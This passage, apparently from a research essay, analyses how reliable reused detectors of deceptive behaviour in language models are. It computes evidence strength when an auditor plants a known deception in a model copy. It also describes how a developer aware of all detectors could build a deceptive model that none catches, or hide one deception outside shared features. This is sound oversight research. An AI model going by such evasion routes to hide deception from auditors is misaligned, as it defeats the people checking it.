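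If unshared structure arises by chance, detectors that read different concepts at different layers might fail fairly independently. Selection makes the failures correlated, because a version chosen for passing all five detectors may pass them all for the same reason. A malicious developer who knows about all five can aim for a model that none of them catches. In that case, s could be close to zero for each known detector, so a detector kept secret would provide stronger evidence.

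An auditor can also test whether the structure is shared, for example by planting a known deceptive behaviour in a copy of the new model and checking whether the reused detector catches it. Suppose the detector would catch it 90% of the time if the structure is shared and 30% of the time if it isn't, since planted behaviours can be unusually easy to detect. A success would raise s from 50% to 75%. If the detector then didn't fire on the original model, the chance that the model is bad would fall to 3.5%.

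The 30% is a guess, and AuditBench suggests that such figures depend heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. The check also works best when deception falls outside the shared features by chance rather than by design. If a developer had deliberately hidden one particular deception outside the shared features, an auditor's planted deception might still use them, and the detector would pass the check while missing the hidden deception.
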